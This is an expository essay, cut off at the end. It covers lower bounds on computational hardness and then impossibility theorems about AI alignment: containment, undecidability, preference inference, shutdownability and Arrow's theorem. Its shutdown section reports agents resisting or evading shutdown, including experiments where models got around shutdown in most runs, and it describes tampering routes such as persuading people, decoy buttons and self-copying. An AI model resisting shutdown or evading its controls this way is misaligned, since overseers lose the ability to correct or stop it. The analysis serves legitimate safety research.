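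A program that simply contains the answer must be at least as long as the answer's Kolmogorov complexity, so this complexity seems to meet the constant-time objection. But it depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes each string's complexity by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for all strings. That difference is negligible for very long strings, but for any one string we can invent a language in which a one-bit program prints it.

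Even in a fixed language, there is a limit to how complex we can prove any particular string to be. Chaitin showed that every sound formal theory, meaning one that proves no false statements about complexity, has such a limit.

1. A program can list all the theorems of the theory by checking every possible proof in order of length. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, including the axioms.
2. We extend it to look for a theorem of the form "the complexity of s is more than 20,000", print the string s from the first one it finds, and stop. Suppose this takes another 1,000 bits. The number 20,000 itself takes only 15 of them.
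3. If the theory proves any theorem of this form, the extended program prints some string s.
4. The extended program has 11,000 bits, so the complexity of s is at most 11,000. The theorem about s is therefore false, which contradicts soundness.
5. So the theory doesn't prove that any string has complexity above 20,000.

Nearly all strings of 30,000 bits have complexity above 20,000. Fewer than 2^20,001 programs have 20,000 bits or fewer, so fewer than one string in 2^9,999 is an exception. The theory can prove that nearly all the strings have complexity this high, but it can't prove it for any particular string.

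Chaitin's proof is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the least natural number that can't be defined in fewer than N characters". If N is large, that phrase defines the number in fewer than N characters. Adding axioms raises the limit, but only by about as many bits as the new axioms contain. By contrast, to prove that a string is simple, we only have to produce a short program that outputs it and run the program.

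Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for the time spent searching. A program can go through all possible proofs from the usual axioms until it finds a proof of a given statement, then print it. This program is only slightly longer than the statement, so every short theorem has a proof with low Kolmogorov complexity, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

We could count only programs that print the string within a time limit. Chaitin's limit would no longer apply, because we could run every short program for the allowed time and see whether any prints the string. But for programs up to 20,000 bits long, this would take about 2^20,001 runs.

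### How long a proof has to be

For a theorem, the length of the shortest proof is a more natural lower bound on the work. Anyone who writes out a full proof has to write at least that many symbols, however they found it.

In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. He stated that the number of steps for the worst formula must grow at least in proportion to n, and he thought it quite possible that it grows no faster than n or n². In that case, a mathematician could choose n so large that there would be no point in thinking further about a problem if the machine found no proof. If n² steps were enough, searching for proofs of ten million symbols would take 10¹⁴ steps, or a little over a day at a billion steps a second.

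The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (2010) describes the letter's question as arguably the first formulation of P versus NP. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (1995) proves Gödel's lower bound and shows that the problem is NP-complete.

Gödel's question is still about a family, since the machine has to handle every formula. Even if P ≠ NP, a particular theorem with a short proof could be easy to prove. The length of a proof also doesn't tell us how hard it was to find. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP is 70 pages long, but the conjecture stayed open for 47 years.

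Some single theorems can be shown to have only enormous proofs. Let T be a sound theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "T has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Gödel's techniques let us write G in the language of arithmetic. If T had a proof of G that short, G would be false, but a sound theory proves no false sentences. So G is true, and every proof of it in T has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. G does have a proof in T, because a proof can go through all the shorter candidates and rule each one out.

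But we have just proved G in a few lines by assuming that T is sound. If we add that assumption to T as an axiom, the shortest proof of G falls from at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols to perhaps a few pages.

Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, shows that there is no computable limit to such savings. It compares arithmetic that refers only to numbers with arithmetic that also refers to sets of numbers, and makes the same comparison at each higher level. For any computable function f, some theorem of the weaker system has a proof of length k in the stronger system but no proof of length f(k) or less in the weaker one. Gödel never provided a proof of the speed-up theorem, according to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the theorem for length measured in steps.

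A similar result has a short proof when we measure length in symbols and add only one axiom. Suppose T can't prove the sentence A, and we add A as an axiom. For every sentence B, the new theory has a short proof of "A or B", since this follows immediately from A. If some computable f limited the savings, then whenever T could prove "A or B" on its own, it would have a proof below a length we could calculate. We could then decide whether T proves "A or B" by checking all proofs up to that length.

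T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with "not A". So such an f would let us decide which sentences follow from T and "not A". But no method can do this for a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, so no such f exists.

The minimum length of a proof therefore depends on both the theorem and the axioms. Mathematicians can change their axioms, and Chaitin thought that needing a new axiom should upset them no more than it upsets physicists.

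### Instance complexity

*Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) proposes a definition of hardness for single instances. The instance complexity of an instance x is the size of the smallest program that gives a definite answer for x, never gives a wrong answer, and always finishes within a time limit. The program may answer "don't know" on other inputs. For any x, one such program stores a description of x with its answer and replies "don't know" to everything else. Ko and colleagues call x intrinsically hard if no such program is much smaller than this one.

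They proved that for any polynomial time limit, every EXPTIME-hard problem has infinitely many instances that are hard in roughly this sense. The theorem has an unspecified constant, though, so we can't use it to determine whether a given instance is one of them. The definition also requires a program that can recognise x among other instances, but a program that just prints "yes" or "no" is enough for someone who only wants to answer x.

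### A finite problem that needs an impossibly large circuit

Theorems about hardness can also matter for finite sets of instances. The best example is a theorem by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, which first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis. Their problem is to decide whether sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers are true. For example, "every non-empty set has a smallest member" is true and "there is a largest number" is false. An algorithm can decide all such sentences, but any Boolean circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates.

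The language has 63 symbols, so each can be encoded in six bits, and the circuit has 3,660 input bits. Each gate can perform any operation on two bits. Stockmeyer and Meyer chose 10¹²⁵ because they estimated that the known universe could hold at most that many tightly packed protons. They assumed a radius of 20 billion light-years. With the current figure of about 46 billion, a few times 10¹²⁵ protons would fit, but the same theorem shows that sentences of 611 symbols need more than 10¹²⁷ gates.

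The proof is another use of Berry's paradox. By Shannon's counting argument, some yes-or-no functions of 429 bits need circuits with more than 2⁴¹⁹ NAND gates (an AND followed by a NOT). Let h be the first of these functions when their truth tables are in alphabetical order. The language can define h in fewer than 500 symbols. Adding an input x, written as a number of about 130 digits, gives a sentence of at most 610 symbols that is true exactly when h(x) = 1.

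A circuit that decided all these sentences could therefore compute h, with a small extra circuit to insert x in the right place. Since h needs a huge circuit, the deciding circuit must be huge too. After allowing for the extra circuit and for gates other than NAND, Stockmeyer and Meyer show that it needs at least 2⁴¹⁶ gates, or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵.

This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption or unspecified constant, and it covers look-up tables, because storing a table also takes gates. Even a circuit that can make random choices, and only has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on each sentence, still needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for sentences of up to 614 symbols. Stockmeyer and Meyer had no numerical bound for quantum circuits, but they expected a similar proof to work for sentences with thousands of symbols.

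The bound takes effect suddenly. For sentences of up to 500 symbols, the theorem requires only about 3 × 10²⁶ gates, and below 482 symbols it gives no bound at all. The bound is also a worst-case result. A circuit that is wrong on at most 10¹²¹ sentences still needs at least 10¹²⁴ gates, but there are about 10¹⁰⁹⁷ strings of 610 symbols, so the hard sentences could be extremely rare. For any one sentence, a circuit that always gives the same output is enough.

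### Problems with no best algorithm

Blum (1967) proved in *A machine-independent theory of the complexity of recursive functions* that some problems have no best algorithm, even approximately, so we can't define their difficulty as the running time of the best one. For one such problem, whenever a program solves it in T(n) steps, another solves it in at most log₂ T(n) steps for all but finitely many inputs n. The new program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem also allows far larger speedups, and it holds for memory and any other resource that satisfies Blum's two axioms.

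Each faster program can be slower on finitely many inputs. The number of steps on any single input can't keep falling forever, so every input must eventually be one of these exceptions.

van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, gives a short version of the proof. We number all programs and choose a function g that grows extremely fast. To define f(n), we run programs 1 to n on input n and give program i a limit of g(n − i) steps. We take the programs that finish in time and that we haven't already crossed off, make f(n) larger than all their outputs, and cross them off.

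If program i computes f, it takes more than g(n − i) steps for every n ≥ i. If it finished within that limit, f would differ from its output.

Most of the work in computing f goes into running the low-numbered programs, which have the highest limits. But we cross off each program at most once, so after some point programs 1 to u no longer affect f. A new program can store the values of f up to that point and ignore programs 1 to u afterwards. Its running time then depends mainly on g(n − u − 1). If u is much larger than i, g(n − u − 1) is far smaller than g(n − i), so the new program is faster than program i.

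We can't calculate how many values to store, because we can't tell in general whether a program we haven't crossed off will ever finish in time. Blum proved that when the speed-up is large enough, no algorithm can turn every program for such a function into a faster one, even though the faster programs exist.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, concluded that no matter how much faster one computer is than another, there are functions for which every program on the fast computer is slower than some other program on the slow one. Meyer and Fischer (1972), in *Computational speed-up by effective operators*, concluded that we can't define a function's complexity as the running time of its fastest program.

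Functions with speed-up can still be hard. Meyer and Fischer's methods also give such functions for which every program exceeds a very high limit chosen in advance. These functions have a lower bound that holds for every program, but no single intrinsic complexity. Blum's functions are artificial, and many ordinary problems don't behave this way. For sorting, for example, merge sort already uses close to the minimum number of comparisons.

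### What a one-off research problem can have

If a research problem has a solution, some program contains that solution and prints it quickly. The problem therefore can't be intrinsically hard in the sense that every program takes a long time to output the solution. If the problem has no solution, it is impossible to solve, which is a different and stronger claim than that it is hard.

A theorem can show that every solution must be large. For proofs, the result depends on the axioms, as it does for the sentence G. For devices, it depends on what the device has to do. Building one circuit that decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols is a one-off engineering project, and Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that it can't succeed. Their theorem applies because the circuit has to answer an enormous number of questions, and such a theorem can't apply to a project with only one question to answer.

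A small solution can still be hard to find, but proving this again requires a family of problems. Finding a particular card in a well-shuffled pile of a million takes 500,000 looks on average because the searcher can't distinguish this pile from the others it might have been. To prove something similar about a research problem, we would have to specify which other problems look the same to the researcher and how likely each one is. Nobody knows how to do this for a question like P versus NP. A worst-case theorem about finding proofs doesn't help much either, because mathematicians don't choose their questions to be worst cases.

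Bounds of this kind also depend on the searcher's knowledge. If the searcher learns that the queen is in the top tenth of the pile, the average falls to about 50,000 looks, although the pile hasn't changed. Finding the first algorithm for 3SUM with an exponent below 2 was also a one-off problem, and despite decades of failure, no theorem had set a minimum on the effort it would take.

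## General impossibility theorems about aligning AI

Some theorems about alignment list requirements and prove that nothing can meet all of them, rather than estimating how much work a solution would take. The theorems below don't depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. But each one replaces alignment with a narrower property that can be defined mathematically, and most of the disagreement is about whether anyone needs exactly that property.

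### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, generalizes the undecidability of the halting problem. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, such as "never prints the word *attack*". For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

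The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "attack". Given a program p and an input x, we write a new program r that runs p on x without displaying anything, then prints "attack". So r prints "attack" if and only if p halts on x. Running the checker on r would therefore determine whether p halts on x, and no algorithm can do that for every p and x.

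For other properties, we only have to change the last line of r. A program that loops forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. We pick a program g for which the opposite holds, and let r finish by running g on r's own input. Then r behaves exactly like g if p halts on x and like the looping program if it doesn't, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

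### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this argument to AI far more intelligent than people. In the paper, a program R receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. To contain R, a control procedure must block it whenever running it on D would harm humans, and allow it otherwise. The proof uses a program that runs any program T on an input I and then calls a routine, HarmHumans. This program harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether harm will follow.

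That theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be only one. To extend the result to a single program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every other program, that D may contain any program, and that R's language includes a harmful operation. One fixed program then raises infinitely many questions, one for each D. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle, and that even in the best case, a test for harmfulness will make some errors. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper from April 2026, goes further and uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably.

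Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers don't need a test for arbitrary programs, only knowledge about the program they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The researchers also rejected the extra assumption, because developers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary code.

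Even a program that runs arbitrary code can be provably safe in some respect. For example, a program could run any code it receives but display only a single 0 or 1 at the end. It could simulate every other program, but it would never print "attack". R is unpredictable only because Alfonseca and colleagues let it perform the harmful operation after any computation.

Rice's theorem also allows a checker that never lets a harmful program through, because it approves only programs that it can prove harmless and blocks everything else. The theorem implies that such a checker must block some harmless programs too, but it doesn't determine how many of those people would want to use.

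Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) works for restricted programs such as train scheduling, but they think the restrictions would make it useless for a machine that takes in the state of the world. This objection is serious in practice, because nobody can state "harms humans" as a precise specification, let alone prove that a large neural network won't harm them. But it applies to current methods of verification and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. CSER's researchers themselves expect complex AI systems to be hard to predict in practice.

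One of the paper's examples is also weaker now. In 2021 there were about 40 Turing machines with only five states that nobody could prove would run forever, and Alfonseca and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it would be to analyse a superintelligence. No algorithm can decide whether a machine will run forever for machines of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration resolved all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof.

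### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that a general test for alignment is impossible and ask what developers can guarantee by design. They define alignment using a judge, a computable function that takes an input and an output and either accepts or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

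Developers can then start from components with proven behaviour and combine them in ways that preserve it. One such design is a filter that runs the judge on each of the model's outputs and replaces any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge accepts. The combined system is aligned by construction, whatever happens inside the model. For example, if a network should output a probability, a very simple filter changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0.

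The filter needs a model that always finishes, since otherwise the judge may never receive an output to evaluate. A standard neural network always finishes because it carries out a fixed number of operations. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might run forever, so developers stop it after a set number of steps. If they build an agent that calls the language model in a loop, the loop needs its own limit.

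Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system always halts, its alignment and other properties are decidable. This is true only if its inputs have a limited length. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program p for n steps, and print "attack" if p has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever prints "attack" requires deciding whether p ever halts.

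Inputs of at most L bits give about 2ᴸ cases, so a checker can in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a manageable amount of work. That is enough to cover every ten-character message at eight bits per character, but it would take about 38 million years at a billion checks per second.

The filter avoids this drawback because it checks only the outputs that actually occur. But Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining its judge is the main difficulty in practice, and that halting by itself doesn't make a system aligned. A judge that saw only a model's text or commands would also have to predict what people and other machines would do with them. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. Undecidability stops being an obstacle if we already have a computable test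 for acceptable behaviour, but nobody has one for human values.

### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

Developers might use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from what they do. This method usually assumes that people choose the best option or come close to it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption.

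The model represents a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, which is a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

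Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is. So if we know nothing about the planner, we can't infer anything about the reward function from the policy.

Suppose Nora takes her umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry.

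| Situation and action | Does Nora do it? | Reward if she is rational | Reward if she does the reverse of what she wants | Reward if she has no goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, takes umbrella | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rain, leaves it | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, takes umbrella | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, leaves it | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A rational Nora picks the action with the higher reward, a contrary Nora picks the one with the lower reward, and a Nora without goals ignores rewards and follows the rule "umbrella if it rains". All three make the same choices in every situation, so we can't tell them apart by watching her for longer. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is another action, and a contrary Nora who hates being dry would say that she likes it. But an AI assistant would need to know which Nora it is helping, because it should hand a rational Nora her umbrella and hide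 it from a contrary one.

Guessing can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward actually received. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about how high regret can be. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function consistent with the observations gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

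### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description.

If a planner and reward function fit Nora's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three descriptions in the table is just the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give a reward of 1 for whatever she does", so all three are among the simplest that fit.

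Even the rational description is poor. If Nora forgets her umbrella one rainy day, that description includes a reward for forgetting it. In a sensible description, she wants to stay dry and sometimes forgets her umbrella.

We also can't use simplicity to tell the sensible description from its opposite. If we reverse every reward and have the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, Nora's behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by little more than two minus signs. We could choose a programming language that makes the true description the shortest, but we would already have to know which description is true.

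Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that sensible descriptions are much more complex than the ones in the table, because a sensible description has to quantify people's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details take 1,000 extra bits, and each bit halves a description's initial probability, the sensible description starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the one without goals. Observing behaviour can't make up the difference, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Even without this argument, the result about reversed rewards shows that simplicity alone can't identify what someone wants.

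They conclude that current methods of this kind can't establish a reasonable reward function "no matter how powerful they become". They compare this with David Hume's point that a description of how things are doesn't by itself imply how they ought to be.

### Which assumptions would be enough

People guess each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think researchers should look for a minimal set.

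A common choice is noisy rationality, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e to the power of its value. If taking the umbrella in the rain is worth 3 more to Nora than leaving it, she takes it about 20 times as often as she leaves it. The model treats the few times she forgets it as mistakes and rules out the contrary description. But it allows only for random errors. If Nora smokes every day while wishing she could stop, the model implies that she wants to smoke. Other researchers have therefore added specific biases to their models, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred people's goals and biases together.

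Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice deciding to call in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites, and the algorithm she follows would show which one she has. But someone reading the algorithm would need to know that one variable represents the cards and another represents Bob's behaviour, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

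Researchers can test some of these assumptions. Noisy rationality predicts that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which an experiment could refute. Researchers could also give people a known goal, for example by paying them for every chess game they win, and measure how their moves differ from the best ones. They could then use the resulting planner to interpret other choices. But this assumes that the players want the money. Someone who hated money and always did the reverse of what they wanted would play exactly the same way.

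Hardly anyone doubts that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite, so it seems reasonable to assume this without a test. The assumption rules out the contrary Nora, but it doesn't settle whether her smoking or her wish to stop better reflects what she wants. People's judgements vary on questions like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. An AI trained on such judgements would not need a theory of rationality, but its developers would have to assume that the judgements are mostly right. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for contested cases like smoking than for cases like umbrellas.

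### Thornley's theorems about shutdown

Developers who can't be sure that an AI has the right goals will at least want to be able to turn it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why these requirements conflict. Here, an agent's preferring one outcome to another means only that it reliably chooses the first over the second.

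In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent does nothing, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one, and that its choice changes nothing else. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers to shut down.

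The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- Moving probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.

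An agent that prefers to keep running prevents the press, because this raises its chance of continuing to run from 50 percent to 90 percent.

The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about when it shuts down. The second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Any improvement to one of two equal options breaks the tie. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most six pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent has a reason to influence the button.

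The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to delay its shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it. Then it would rather find nothing today, find 101 facts tomorrow and shut down the day after than find 50 facts today and shut down tomorrow. So it will give up 50 facts today to delay its shutdown by a day. A more patient agent would give up more, but an agent with no patience would not be very useful.

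Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that keeps it from tampering with the button. The table shows what each main proposal gives up.

| Proposal | Premise it gives up | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the agent's rewards so that it is always indifferent to the button | Preferences don't depend on what else is available | The agent can still fail to be shutdownable in other ways |
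| Train an aversion to tampering | The agent doesn't care about tampering as such | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
| Rank safety above every other reward | The agent doesn't care about tampering as such | The agent must recognise every kind of tampering |
| Train preferences only between runs of equal length | Complete preferences | The agent may lose the benefits of longer runs |
| Make the agent impatient | Patience | The agent becomes less useful |
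| Have the agent treat a shutdown request as a warning | The agent prefers to keep running | The agent must care about what the warning concerns |

The most obvious proposal is to give the agent an aversion to tampering with its shutdown button, but an agent trained not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether an agent has learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones, or whether a large enough incentive would override it.

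*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward, added up over time, can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain broad type. It then replaces the single reward with several and ranks those for safety first, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety violation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines a similar ranking with incomplete preferences. Ranking makes an agent's aversion to tampering strong enough to outweigh any gain at the task, but the safety reward still has to identify tampering in all its forms.

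### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thornley points out that people have incomplete preferences too. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

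He then asks what such an agent would do if its training had failed badly and it wanted only to make paperclips. It can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort to resist.

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Chance of a long run | Paperclips in a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

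An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent only compares runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it allows shutdown. He proves that, under some further conditions, such agents never resist shutdown when resisting means giving up something they value. The proof doesn't require the agent to have good goals or to understand what people count as tampering.

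One objection is that incomplete preferences let others exploit an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but developers only need it to be possible.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's approach makes agents less useful. In simple games, Thornley's collaborators trained agents to choose randomly between short and long runs. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. If it chooses each half the time, it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would always choose the long run and get 100. The agent still gets the maximum usefulness score in these experiments, because the score compares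 each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad notes that the researchers know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

### Whether useful agents would resist

Thorstad thinks the theorems give little reason to expect agents to resist shutdown when it matters, because they leave out what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. Suppose an agent values normal operation at 10, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request to shut down raises its estimate to 5 percent, continuing is worth about −40, so the agent will prefer to shut down. This agent can satisfy all six conditions of the first theorem. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes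 might instead violate the last condition, since it would object to tampering with the button after someone had asked it to stop.

Both replies assume an agent that gives some weight to human interests. The paperclip agent would learn from the request only that someone was about to press the button. Thornley wants a guarantee that covers such an agent, whereas Thorstad thinks an AI that doesn't always do what we want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an explicit warning. The theorems can't settle their disagreement, which depends on which goals AI systems acquire.

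Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a theorem that addresses this more directly. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces one that favours continuing. When there are many such states, most reward functions favour continuing. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely, since it implies that training has no influence on behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino garden snake, even if it has never encountered one.

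The experiments that Thorstad reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. These results support Thorstad's view that a clear request makes a large difference. But the models date from 2025 and nothing important was at stake, so the results are weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do to protect a goal.

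### Combining many people's values

Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, and notes that this is false. Suppose three people rank three possible rules for an AI system. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any combination of people's rankings of at least three options into a collective ranking. He required unanimity (if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B) and independence (the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B). The only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, where one person's strict preferences always prevail.

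The proof uses the circular pattern. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. Suppose we split any decisive group into two parts, where the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Everyone in the group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C.

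If the collective ranking also puts B above A, the second part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so the first part has prevailed on A and C against everyone else. By independence, the same part would prevail on that pair however people ranked the third option.

A group that prevails on one pair also prevails on others. Suppose a group can put A above B against everyone else. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B first. The collective ranking then has A above B and, by unanimity, B above C, so it has A above C even if everyone outside the group prefers C to A. Repeating this step covers every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive by itself. We can keep splitting the decisive group until it is a single person.

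Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. It concludes that any voting rule meeting Arrow's conditions must give all authority to one of the people providing feedback. It also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that unanimity can conflict with even minimal individual rights.

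Sen's own example involves a prude, a second person who enjoys scandal, and a single copy of a shocking book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second person enjoy it. The second person would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide whether he reads the book, then the second person reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the second person reading it, so these requirements also form a cycle.

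Under Arrow's theorem, developers can train an AI on many people's feedback without making it obey just one of them, provided they give up one of the theorem's other conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a huge literature explores the consequences of doing so.

| Proposal | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Give each option points for its place in each person's ranking | Independence |
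| Ask how strongly people feel and add up the answers | The rule uses only rankings |
| Use majority voting only where opinions lie along a single scale | The rule works for every combination of rankings |
| Choose a winner without ranking the other options | The result is a full ranking |

Using a rule that only chooses winners doesn't help much, because a similar theorem covers such rules. Adding up how strongly people feel requires some way to compare one person's feelings with another's, and people could exaggerate.

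Points are easier to collect, but the result can depend on options that have no chance of winning. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with two points for first place and one for second. B wins with 7 points to 6 for A. If the last two people change their ranking to B, A, C, then A wins with 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Similarly, a developer using such a rule could influence which behaviour wins by choosing which other answers people rank.

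## Costs of agreeing on goals and checking behaviour

Arrow's theorem shows that a certain combination of requirements cannot be met, however much effort people put in. Other theorems leave open the possibility of alignment and measure the effort it would take. Some measure how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree about goals, and others measure the work needed to check what a system does.

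### How long two people need to agree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest, perfectly rational people can't agree to disagree if they start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two estimates must be equal. They may have to talk for a long time before they agree. Aumann set no limit on how long, but Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives one.

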